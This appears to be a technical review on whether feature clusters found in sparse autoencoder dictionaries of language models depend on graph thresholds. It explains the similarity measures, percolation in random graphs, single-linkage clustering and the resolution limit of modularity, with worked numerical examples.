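# Are Feature Clusters in Neural Networks Artifacts of Graph Thresholds?

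## How a threshold turns feature similarities into clusters

A feature cluster is a set of neural network features that researchers group together because they point in similar directions or activate on similar text. To find clusters, researchers usually compare every pair of features, link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and identify groups in the resulting graph. They have interpreted these groups as concepts, topics or working parts of a language model. But the groups also depend on the threshold and on several choices made before and after applying it, so a cluster may reflect the model or the procedure.

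### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in every layer. The individual entries in this list, called neurons, are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a particular mix of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. A feature is one of these directions, treated as a single unit of meaning.

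A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength (zero or more) on the given input, and b is a constant. The m directions form the dictionary, which is stored in the SAE's decoder. The encoder computes the strengths. Training minimizes the error of the sum plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. SAEs remain in use. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der and colleagues describe them as a valuable tool.

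### Why researchers look for groups

One reason is that a single sentence can activate thousands of features, and related ideas are scattered across many of them, as Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) point out in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*.

Features also come in families. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, and one of 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry", and shows that such splitting is not robust. The size of such a family may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary and tell us little about how the model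 divides up mathematics.

Some groups are more likely to reflect structure in the model itself. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that certain concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week lie on a circle in the activations, and an SAE with enough features covers the circle with many similar directions. No single direction captures the circle, so the group is the natural unit. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) switch off or amplify a whole group and observe how the model's answer changes.

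### Four measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions in the decoder:

cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine of two features, which is calculated without any text, equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since dᵢ is what feature i adds to the reconstructed activations, two features with a high cosine make nearly the same contribution.

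The other measures need a corpus. Pearson correlation uses the strengths aₜ and bₜ of two features on each token t, with means ā and b̄:

r = Σₜ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σₜ(aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ(bₜ − b̄)²)

The correlation between two features measures how closely their activation strengths rise and fall together in a straight-line relationship. Its meaning depends on how much text it is computed from. If two features both fire on only the same single token of a short prompt, their correlation on that prompt is exactly 1, whatever they do in other texts.

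To compute the Jaccard similarity or the phi coefficient between two features, researchers mark each feature as "on" or "off" in every stretch of text. They then count the stretches where both features are on (n₁₁), only the first is on (n₁₀), only the second is on (n₀₁), and neither is on (n₀₀).

Jaccard = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁+n₁₀)(n₀₁+n₀₀)(n₁₁+n₀₁)(n₁₀+n₀₀))

Jaccard is the number of stretches where both features are on, divided by the number where at least one is on. Phi is the Pearson correlation of the two on/off variables, and it is zero when the features coincide exactly as often as chance predicts. Jaccard can be well above zero for unrelated features if both are common. For example, if two unrelated features are each on in half of all stretches, then by chance both are on in a quarter of them and at least one is on in three quarters. Phi is then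 0 but Jaccard is 1/3, so a Jaccard cutoff of 0.1 would link the pair.

Deciding whether a feature is on or off requires a separate cutoff on its strength. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, count a feature as on when its strength exceeds 1, and two features as co-occurring when both are on somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, set the cutoff at 20% of each feature's maximum strength, because the maxima vary widely between features. Winnicki and colleagues use sentences as the unit of text, then paragraphs and chapters. The choice of unit can change which features co-occur, since two features that never appear in the same sentence may appear together in every chapter.

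The measures agree only in part. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions also tend to have a higher phi, though less so in layer 0 than in layer 12. Every co-firing measure they tried recovered a group of code and math features. Balcells and colleagues found cosine similarity of little use for comparing features in different layers, where the same direction may have a different meaning. A LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes groups that were built from activations and look coherent but align only weakly with cosine similarity. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), which compares features by the tokens around their strong activations, finds families such as code-like templates that clustering by cosine similarity misses. The choice of measure can therefore lead two teams to different groups in the same SAE,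 even before they choose a threshold for the graph.

### From similarities to groups

A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs. Most similarities are close to zero, and dropping them makes the rest manageable.

Researchers often drop features as well. Deng and colleagues remove those that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus because they are too generic. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) excludes features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples, because estimates from so few cases are unreliable. Winnicki and colleagues regard this filtering as part of the modelling, since punctuation and formatting features shape the graph if they stay in.

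The next step is to decide which pairs of features get an edge. The simplest rule connects every pair whose similarity is above a fixed value. A second rule connects a fixed share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, which fixes the mean degree (the average number of edges per feature). Connecting the top 1% of pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features gives each feature 164 edges on average. A third rule connects each feature to its few nearest neighbours, however near or far they are. The edges can be weighted by similarity or all count as 1. The unweighted version discards the difference between a pair just above the cutoff and a pair far above it, as Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Introduction to correlation networks*, a review that covers brain, gene and financial data.

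They also report that there is no consensus on how to choose the cutoff, although results are often sensitive to it. Studies of SAE features have chosen it in different ways. Bricken and colleagues drew one of their graphs with a cutoff of about 0.4, which kept it small enough to display while still showing some of the splitting. Balcells and colleagues wanted to separate equivalent features from merely similar ones, so they read the written descriptions of random pairs, judged whether the meanings matched, and adjusted the cutoff until it settled near 0.95. This ties the cutoff to a judgement about meaning, but the descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and, as the team acknowledges, were sometimes wrong.

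The last step divides the graph into groups, which can be connected components or communities. A connected component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges and that has no edge to any other node. Finding components requires no further settings, but adding a single edge between two components merges them. A community is a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than some reference model predicts. Algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden search for a division of the graph that scores well on a measure of this excess, usually modularity. A community can have edges to nodes outside it, so one component may contain many communities.

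The methods in use differ at nearly every step. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures similarity by normalized mutual information, which is based on how much information one feature's on/off state gives about the other's, and discards communities of fewer than four features. *SAE-Xplainers* (2026), which studies models of extreme Earth events, describes each feature by a set of rules and then compares the rules.

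| Work | Similarity | Edges kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B | decoder cosine | two nearest neighbours per feature, if at least 0.5 | components (about 2,700) |
| Deng and colleagues | Pearson over one prompt, adjacent layers | above 0.9 | components |
| Balcells and colleagues | Pearson, Jaccard and others, adjacent layers | at least 0.1 | Louvain or Leiden communities |
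| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | normalized mutual information | top 1% of pairs, weighted | Leiden communities (814) |
| *SAE-Xplainers* | Jaccard distance between rule sets | closest pairs below a set distance | components |

### A worked example

Take six invented features, each of which responds to one word, with these similarities:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Sunday | church | prayer | choir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
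| Monday | 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Tuesday | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| church | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| prayer | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.55 |
| choir | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, only Monday and Tuesday get an edge. The components are one pair and four single features.

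A cutoff of 0.5 gives six edges and two components. One component contains Monday, Tuesday and Sunday, and the other contains church, prayer and choir. An analyst would probably label them "days" and "religion".

Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 adds an edge between Sunday and church, which joins all six features into a single component. Monday and choir are now in the same component although their similarity is 0.03. This chaining happens because two features need only a path of edges between them to share a component, even if they are not similar to each other. In a large graph, chaining can begin abruptly as the cutoff falls, a change called the percolation transition. A community detection method run on the same seven edges would still split the graph between Sunday and church, because each side has three internal edges and only one edge connects them.

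These groupings all come from the same table of similarities. Every cutoff from 0.45 to just under 0.62 gives two groups, and whether that range is wide depends on the similarity measure and on the range that unstructured data would give. Engels and colleagues saw the same three outcomes in Mistral 7B when they varied the cutoff: all features in one cluster, an identifiable days-of-the-week group at intermediate cutoffs, and every feature on its own.

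### Three meanings of "artifact"

Calling a cluster an artifact can mean that it comes from the choice of cutoff. The six-feature group above is an example, since it exists at 0.4 but is gone at 0.45. Two tests together help check for this. A threshold sweep repeats the analysis over a range of cutoffs, and a null model uses a random version of the data to show which groups the same cutoff produces when there are no real ones. Surviving a wide range of cutoffs is only partial evidence that a cluster is real, because a dictionary full of near-duplicate features would also produce clusters that survive.

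A cluster can also be an artifact of the clustering algorithm. Some algorithms return as many groups as the user requests. Engels and colleagues set spectral clustering, which divides features using the whole similarity matrix, to 1,000 clusters for GPT-2, and Li and colleagues looked at divisions into two and three. The researchers chose these numbers, so they are not findings. Community detection methods determine the number of groups themselves, but they tend to favor certain sizes. One community that Balcells and colleagues obtained from a Pearson graph combined two concepts, the names "Allen" and "Adams". Researchers can test whether such features belong together or the method merged them by running other algorithms and settings on the same graph, and by simulating data with planted clusters, where the right answer is known.

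In the remaining sense, the group is a real regularity, stable under any reasonable cutoff and algorithm, but it doesn't come from what the model learned to compute. One possible source is the text. Bricken and colleagues write that dictionary learning on activations "mixes data and model properties". Two of their three base64 features respond mainly to letters and to digits respectively, and they trace this division to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It joins adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit means the next character is not a digit. Another possible source is the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and in many settings got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A third is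 the SAE itself. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held feature directions or activation patterns at random values and nearly matched fully trained SAEs on common tests. Both results concern single features, so they give reason to suspect the same of groups but don't prove it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* offers a more direct case, in which the paper's method for building graphs normally yields an empty graph for the MP-SAE, a variant whose design can keep similar features from firing together.

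Threshold sweeps cannot settle this last question, because a regularity in the text is just as stable as one in the model. Li and colleagues show that features which fire together also lie close together, far more than chance would predict, but say they have not explained why this structure forms. Running the same pipeline on untrained models, shuffled data and retrained dictionaries helps, as does intervening on the model. When Deng and colleagues switched off the component for China in a prompt about its capital, Gemma 2 2B's top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid. This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but weaker evidence that they are grouped correctly. In translation and verb tasks, single components did not adequately represent a concept, and the team had to combine several by hand.

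## Theory: when connected groups merge into one giant component

In the six-feature example, one extra edge joined two groups into one component. In the same way, edges can chain most of a large graph together, even when its features have no groups. Probability theory predicts when this happens in data without structure, which gives a first reference point for judging a real feature graph.

### The giant component of a random graph

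The simplest graph without structure is the random graph, in which every pair of n nodes gets an edge with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs. Its mean degree is c = p(n − 1). In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) added edges to a nearly equivalent graph and found that a giant component appears abruptly above about n/2 edges, or a mean degree of 1.

Its size follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of nodes in the giant component, and pick any node. For each of the other n − 1 nodes, the probability that it belongs to the giant component and also has an edge to the chosen node is pS. The chosen node stays outside only if this fails for all of them, which has probability (1 − pS)ⁿ⁻¹, or about exp(−cS) in a large graph. That probability must equal 1 − S, so

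S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. When c is 1 or less, 1 − exp(−cS) is smaller than S for every positive S, so there is no other solution and no giant component. When c is above 1, the right-hand side is larger than S just above zero but smaller than S at S = 1, so the two sides must be equal somewhere in between. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows this crossing graphically. At c = 2, the crossing is at S ≈ 0.80, so about 80% of the nodes are in one component.

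Intuitively, the value 1 matters because following edges outward from a node leads to about c new nodes from each node reached. The search soon dies out if c is below 1, but it may continue through much of the graph if c is above 1.

A random graph also has many small components, which an analyst could mistake for clusters. With 16,384 nodes and a mean degree of 1, about 6,000 nodes have no edges. The rest form roughly 2,200 components, of which about 650 contain at least four nodes. As the mean degree c rises past 1, the giant component absorbs most of these. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* shows that a node outside the giant component belongs to a component of 1/(1 − c + cS) nodes on average, where S is the fraction of nodes in the giant component. This average is about 11 at c = 1.1 and 1.7 at c = 2.

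In a finite graph, the change is steep rather than instantaneous. In *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, Nachmias and Peres describe a window around mean degree 1 with a width of the order n^(−1/3). Inside this window, the largest component has roughly n^(2/3) nodes, and its size varies between random graphs. For 16,384 nodes, the window is about 0.04 wide and the largest component has around 650 nodes. For 100 nodes, the window is about 0.2 wide, so a sweep over a small graph shows a gradual rise produced by the same mechanism.

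Connecting the last nodes outside the giant component takes many more edges. Erdős and Rényi had shown earlier that the whole graph becomes connected near ½ n ln n edges, a mean degree of about 9.7 for 16,384 nodes. The rule that keeps the top 1% of pairs produces far more edges than this. A random graph that dense is a single component, so an analyst who uses this rule will usually need community detection to divide it.

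### Random directions in many dimensions

Features are directions, so a better baseline starts from random unit vectors in d dimensions and links the pairs whose cosine exceeds a cutoff. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with another vector is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosines therefore have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and for large d they nearly follow a normal distribution.

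At cutoff t the mean degree is then

c(t) ≈ (n − 1) · (1 − Φ(t√d))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the length of an activation vector in Gemma 2 2B. The standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021. A mean degree of 1 requires each pair to exceed the cutoff with probability 1 in 16,383, which happens 3.84 standard deviations above zero. The giant component should therefore appear near a cosine of 0.080. A mean degree of 2 requires 3.67 standard deviations, or a cosine of about 0.076.

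The table applies the random-graph equation to this case and to vectors in 100 dimensions, using the exact distribution of the cosines.

| Mean degree | Share of features in the giant component | Cutoff, 2,304 dimensions | Cutoff, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.083 | 0.388 |
| 1 | none | 0.080 | 0.373 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.371 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.078 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.076 | 0.357 |
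| 3 | 94% | 0.074 | 0.348 |

In 2,304 dimensions, lowering the cutoff by only 0.006 is enough for the largest component to grow from a negligible share of the features to 94%. This happens partly because S rises steeply once c passes 1, and partly because the cutoff is far out in the tail of the cosine distribution, where lowering it by 0.001 adds about 20% more edges. A threshold sweep in steps of 0.01 could miss the whole transition and show only a jump.

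The transition also occurs at a higher cutoff when the dictionary is larger. With 65,536 random features in the same 2,304 dimensions, it occurs near 0.087, because each feature has more partners whose similarity to it could exceed the cutoff by chance. A fixed cutoff of 0.083 would leave the smaller dictionary in fragments and put most of the larger one into a single component.

The 100-dimensional column matters because learned features may not spread evenly over the available space. If λᵢ is the share of their total squared length along the i-th principal axis, random vectors with the same spread have a mean squared cosine of Σλᵢ². The inverse, 1/Σλᵢ², works as an effective dimension. It equals 2,304 when all 2,304 shares are equal and can be much lower when a few directions dominate.

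With an effective dimension of 100, the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the transition moves to a cutoff of about 0.37. At a cutoff of 0.3, evenly spread random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would have no edges, so any component among the real features would look meaningful by comparison. But random vectors with an effective dimension of 100 would have about 19 edges each and form one component. The real features should therefore be compared with random vectors that have the same uneven spread, as in covariance-matched simulations. The effective dimension alone gives only an estimate, because two sets of vectors can share it and still differ in how often they produce very high cosines.

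### Where the random-graph approximation fails

These figures come from an equation that assumes independent edges, but edges between vectors are not independent. If features A and B both lie close to C, they tend to lie close to each other. Graphs of nearby points therefore contain more triangles than random graphs, and an edge that closes a triangle joins two points that were already connected.

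This effect is large in low dimensions. Hartigan (1981), in *Consistency of Single Linkage for High-Density Clusters*, cites a simulation by Pike and Seager with 4,000 circles placed at random in a square. The circles connected both pairs of opposite sides only when each overlapped about 4.5 others on average. *The geometry of the giant component of random geometric graphs* (2026) states more generally that, in any fixed dimension of two or more, the critical mean degree is a constant above 1 that depends on the dimension.

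Most of the effect disappears in high dimensions. In the 2,304-dimensional example at mean degree 1, two neighbours of the same feature share an edge with a probability of roughly 0.02%, compared with 0.006% in a random graph. In 100 dimensions the probability is roughly 0.5%, about 80 times the random-graph value, but so few edges form triangles that the transition should stay close to a mean degree of 1.

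Hunter, Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *Distinguishability threshold for random geometric graphs*, study the stricter question of when no statistical test could tell the two kinds of graph apart. They prove that for fairly dense graphs this happens once d is much larger than n³p³(ln 1/p)³. For sparser graphs the formula is a conjecture, apart from a nearly matching result at mean degrees near 1. For 16,384 features at mean degree 1, it gives a dimension of roughly 900. A dimension of 2,304 is only modestly above this and 100 is well below it, so counting triangles might reveal the geometry in either case. The giant component is a much coarser property and can still appear at nearly the same point in both graphs. The formula describes a limit as n grows, so it is only a rough guide at a given dictionary size.

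Uneven degrees, by contrast, make the giant component appear at a lower mean degree. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (Cantwell, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gave every pair of nodes a normally distributed score, with correlations between scores that share a node. The giant component appeared at mean degree 1 when the scores were uncorrelated, and at a lower mean degree with stronger correlation or more nodes, because some nodes became hubs with many edges. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* gives a more general condition for random graphs with a known set of degrees. It shows that a giant component exists when nodes have more second neighbours than first neighbours on average. Clusters in a feature dictionary with a few very generic features could therefore merge at a lower mean degree than the table suggests.

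### Two planted groups

Real clusters change the sequence of events. Suppose a dictionary contains two groups of 100 features each. Cosines average 0.40 within a group and 0.05 between groups, both with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the cosines of different pairs are independent. This model is simplified, since the cosines of actual vectors constrain one another, but it makes the expected number of edges easy to calculate.

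| Cutoff | Edges per feature within its group | Expected edges between the groups | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.00001 | fragments |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.03 | two, one per group |
| 0.35 | 68 | 13.5 | one |

A cutoff of 0.65 lies 2.5 standard deviations above the within-group average, so the mean degree is below 1 and more than half of the features have no edge. At 0.50 each group is far past its own transition and forms a single connected piece, while the chance of even one edge between the groups is about 3%. The components then match the planted clusters exactly. At 0.35 all 200 features belong to the same component, even though a feature is still about 500 times more likely to have an edge to a given member of its own group than to a given member of the other.

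A single edge is enough to merge the groups, as the edge between Sunday and church did earlier. Of the 10,000 pairs between the groups, only the most similar one determines when they merge. That pair typically has a cosine near 0.42, although the average between the groups is 0.05. The other 9,999 pairs have no influence, even though they are good evidence that the groups are separate.

Larger groups merge at higher cutoffs. With 1,000 features per group and the same cosine distributions, there are a million pairs between the groups, and a cutoff of 0.50 produces about 3.4 bridges on average. That cutoff separated the smaller groups almost perfectly, but it would merge the larger ones about 97% of the time. Cutoffs from about 0.53 to 0.65 still work, but this range is higher and somewhat narrower than the one for the smaller groups. A cutoff tuned on a small dictionary may therefore fail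 on a large one.

The bridges in this calculation arise by chance, but in a real dictionary some come from features that belong to both groups, such as the Sunday feature in the earlier example. Collecting more data would not remove those bridges.

### Components at every cutoff form a tree

Instead of choosing one cutoff, an analyst can record the components at every cutoff. As the cutoff falls, components merge but never split, so the record forms a tree. This tree is the output of single-linkage clustering, a method that Hartigan traces to 1951. Single linkage starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of features in different groups. Cutting the tree at level t gives exactly the components of the graph thresholded at t, as *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) notes.

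The tree for the six features has five mergers. Monday and Tuesday merge at 0.85, church and prayer merge at 0.72, choir joins church and prayer at 0.66, and Sunday joins Monday and Tuesday at 0.62. The two groups then merge at 0.45, the similarity between Sunday and church. These five similarities determine the tree, and the other ten could be lower without changing it. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 16,383 of the about 134 million similarities determine the tree.

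Two other linkage rules are less prone to chaining. Average linkage compares groups by the mean similarity between their members and would merge the days and the religious features only at 0.15. Complete linkage uses the least similar pair and would merge them only at 0.03. Hartigan quotes statisticians who regarded single linkage as obsolete because of chaining. Yet single linkage has a theoretical advantage over both.

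### When single linkage recovers dense regions

Hartigan treats the data as a random sample from a probability density and defines a real cluster as a connected region where the density exceeds some level. Two clusters are separate if every path between them passes through a region of lower density. Hartigan asks whether single linkage finds these clusters as the sample grows.

In one dimension, single linkage recovers two dense regions separated by a low-density valley. The largest gap between neighbouring points settles at the bottom of the valley, and single linkage splits the data there. In two or more dimensions, full recovery is impossible. At any fixed mean degree, some points in a dense region have no neighbour within the cutoff distance. If an analyst relaxes the cutoff until the component includes all of them, the component also extends across the valley and takes in nearly all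 of the other region.

Hartigan therefore proved a weaker result. If the valley is deep enough, there is a cutoff at which each dense region has its own large component. Each component contains a fixed fraction of its region's points and passes close to every part of the region, but leaves out some points. The proof relies on percolation. The expected number of neighbours within the cutoff distance is proportional to the local density, so as the cutoff loosens, a giant component forms in the dense regions first and in the valley later. Single linkage can separate the regions at cutoffs between these two stages.

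How deep the valley must be depended on whether there is a single critical density below which all components stay small and above which exactly one is large. Hartigan could not settle this. Penrose (1995), in *Single Linkage Clustering and Continuum Percolation*, linked the clusters directly to continuum percolation, the theory of overlapping balls placed at random points in space. Penrose showed that the large components at the percolation threshold can be used to detect the population clusters. According to Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, this closes the gap in Hartigan's result, and any valley lower than the regions on either side is deep enough.

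By the same standard, Hartigan found average and complete linkage "hopelessly inconsistent". Their final groups depend on the range of the data rather than its density. So single linkage is the better founded method if clusters are dense regions separated by sparse ones, but a poor one if every member of a cluster should resemble every other.

These guarantees may not carry over well to feature dictionaries. They apply as the number of points grows in a fixed dimension, whereas a dictionary may have only seven features per dimension. They also assume that points are drawn independently from a density, but an SAE learns its features jointly. Chaudhuri and colleagues repair single linkage by admitting a point to the graph only once it has k neighbours within a given distance, an idea related to density-based trees such as HDBSCAN. Their main guarantee needs k to be of the order d ln n. For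 16,384 features (n) in 2,304 dimensions (d), d ln n is about 22,000, which is more than the number of features. The requirement may be less severe if the features lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

### Interpreting a sharp transition

A sharp transition in a feature graph is not evidence for or against real clusters, because both random directions and the two planted groups produce one. In the planted groups, the largest component grows rapidly inside each group near a cutoff of 0.63, then doubles when the groups merge near 0.42. The transition does mean that the components just below the critical cutoff are of little use, since most features are in the same one, and that small changes near this cutoff can completely change the result.

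The position of the transition is more informative. Real and generated images both show a transition, and *Manifold Percolation* (Tong, 2025) compares them by measuring the difference between their critical distances. The samples must be the same size, because the critical distance shrinks as points are added. For a feature dictionary, the corresponding comparison is with an equal number of random vectors that have the same spread.

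An analyst can also compare the size of the largest component with the size expected from the mean degree. A random graph with a mean degree of five has over 99% of its nodes in one component. If a feature graph with the same mean degree has only 5% of its nodes in its largest component, its edges must be concentrated within parts of the graph. Those parts could be real clusters, but a small set of hubs or many near-duplicate features could have the same effect.

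Hartigan also suggested a test based on the second-largest cluster. In structureless data one component absorbs the rest, so two large components at the same cutoff are a sign of real separation. In the planted example, each holds half of the features. But Hartigan's theory covers only clusters with a substantial share of the points, with 5% as a suggested working minimum. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that minimum is more than 800 features, while a family of weekday features might have only seven.

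Such small families should be compared with the number of groups of that size expected by chance at the same cutoff. At a cosine of 0.10, evenly spread random directions in 2,304 dimensions would give about 100 linked pairs and one or two groups of three, so a component of seven weekday features would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But if the effective dimension were 100, the same cutoff would give each random vector about 2,600 edges, and the weekdays would share a component with everything else.

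## Theory: why community detection has a preferred cluster size

Community detection can divide a graph even after most features have merged into one component. But the score that most community detection methods maximize depends on the number of edges in the whole graph. Changing the cutoff changes that number, which can cause the method to merge two groups even when every edge within and between them stays the same.

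### Modularity

Newman and Girvan introduced this score, called modularity, in 2004. For a graph with m edges, the modularity of a division into groups is

Q = Σₛ [ eₛ/m − γ · (Kₛ/2m)² ]

where eₛ is the number of edges inside group s and Kₛ is its total degree, the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second, with γ = 1, is the share that would lie there on average if we rewired the edges at random while each node kept its degree. The resolution parameter γ is 1 in the original definition. Larger values penalize groups with a high total degree more heavily, so they favor many small groups. In a weighted graph, sums of edge weights replace the counts.

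In the six-feature graph at a cutoff of 0.4, the day features and the religious features each have three of the seven edges within the group and a total degree of 7, so Q = 2 · (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six features in one group gives Q = 0, so maximizing modularity separates the two groups.

Finding the best division of a large graph takes too long, so researchers use fast approximations. The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own group, moves single nodes to neighbouring groups as long as the score rises, then treats each group as one node and repeats. The Leiden algorithm adds a step that can break up a group before it becomes one node, which guarantees that the final groups are connected.

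### The resolution limit

Suppose we merge groups A and B, which have e edges between them. The share of edges inside groups rises by e/m, and the penalty rises by γ·K_A·K_B/2m². Merging therefore improves the score whenever

e > γ · K_A · K_B / 2m

With γ = 1, the right-hand side is the number of edges expected between the two groups at random. If the groups have the same total degree K and a single edge joins them, merging pays when

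K < √(2m)

This is the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) derived in *Resolution limit in community detection*. In a large graph, the expected number of edges between two small groups is below 1, so even one edge exceeds it. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) stress in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the condition doesn't depend on how the edges inside each group are arranged. The condition also doesn't account for statistical significance. *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) points out that the extra edges may have appeared by chance, and that one false edge can make two small communities inseparable.

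In the six-feature example, each of the two groups has a total degree of 7, so merging them raises the score once 2m exceeds 49. Adding only 18 edges elsewhere in the graph brings m to 25, and the highest-scoring division then puts Monday and choir in the same group, even though the six features and their seven edges haven't changed.

Fortunato and Barthélemy's best-known example is a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every pair of nodes has an edge. Each clique has five nodes and ten edges, and one edge connects it to the next clique. The graph has 330 edges, and each clique has a total degree of 22, below the limit of √660 ≈ 25.7.

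| Division | Share of edges inside groups | Penalty | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single cliques | 0.909 | 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of neighbours | 0.955 | 0.067 | 0.888 |

Pairs of cliques score higher than separate cliques, although most people would say the ring has 30 groups. With fewer than 22 cliques, separate cliques score higher than pairs. Once there are more than 66, groups of three also score higher than pairs.

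Fortunato and Barthélemy also calculated that the connected graph with m edges and the highest possible modularity has about √m groups, each with about √m internal edges. For 16,384 features with a mean degree of 2, that means about 128 groups. A real graph may have a different number of communities at its highest modularity, but the calculation shows that modularity has a built-in scale set by the size of the graph.

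The value √(2m) applies to groups with a single edge between them. Groups with more edges between them can merge at larger sizes, and in the extreme case each can have up to m/4 internal edges. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) concludes that a community with a total degree around √m or less could be one group or several, and that it is impossible to tell which from the division alone.

Fortunato and Barthélemy looked for such hidden groups in five real networks by maximizing modularity again inside each community. They warn that this procedure may not find the right subgroups. The gene-regulation network of yeast went from 9 communities to 57, and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* from 4 to 15. These counts fit the theory but don't prove that the smaller groups are real, since sparse graphs without groups can also have divisions with high modularity.

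### How the cutoff moves the limit

In a graph of n features with mean degree c, 2m equals nc, so the limit is √(nc). Lowering the cutoff raises c and therefore the limit. The table shows the effect for 16,384 features. The last column gives the largest clique that would merge with another of the same size if a single edge joined them and neither had any other outside edges.

| Mean degree | Limit on total degree | Largest clique that merges |
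|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | 13 features |
| 10 | 405 | 20 features |
| 164 (top 1% of pairs) | 1,638 | 40 features |

A clique of 20 features with one outside edge has a total degree of 381. At mean degree 2, it stays separate from an equal clique. At mean degree 10, the two merge, even though both were already complete and could not gain internal edges. In practice, a lower cutoff would also give the cliques more outside edges. These raise the cliques' total degree, which works against merging, but any edges between the two cliques favor it.

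Unequal groups merge when the product of their total degrees is below 2m. Even at mean degree 2, the 20-feature clique would absorb a neighbouring clique of nine. Small families are the most likely to merge. A clique of seven weekday features with one outside edge has a total degree of 43, and it merges with a similar family in any graph with at least 925 edges, which a graph of 925 features has at mean degree 2.

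Community detection also fails to repair chaining in small components. In *Modularity and random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) prove that no optimal division splits a component with fewer than √(2m) edges. At mean degree 2, this applies to every component with up to 181 edges. If a single mistaken edge holds such a component together, removing that edge separates the two sides in every optimal division but changes the best modularity score by less than 2/m, or about 0.0001 in this graph. A steady score across cutoffs is therefore poor evidence that the groups stay the same.

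The cutoff itself can create the problem. Good and colleagues compared the ring with a weighted graph of the same cliques that spreads each clique's two units of outside weight evenly over all the others. Each clique has the same total degree in both graphs, but in the weighted graph merging cliques never raises modularity, because the weight between any two of them stays below its expected value. Thresholding makes a graph more like the ring, since it deletes the many weak similarities between groups and keeps a few strong ones as full edges. Keeping all the weights could therefore help, although real similarities are less even than in this example, and Good and colleagues expect dense weighted graphs to have more divisions with nearly equal modularity.

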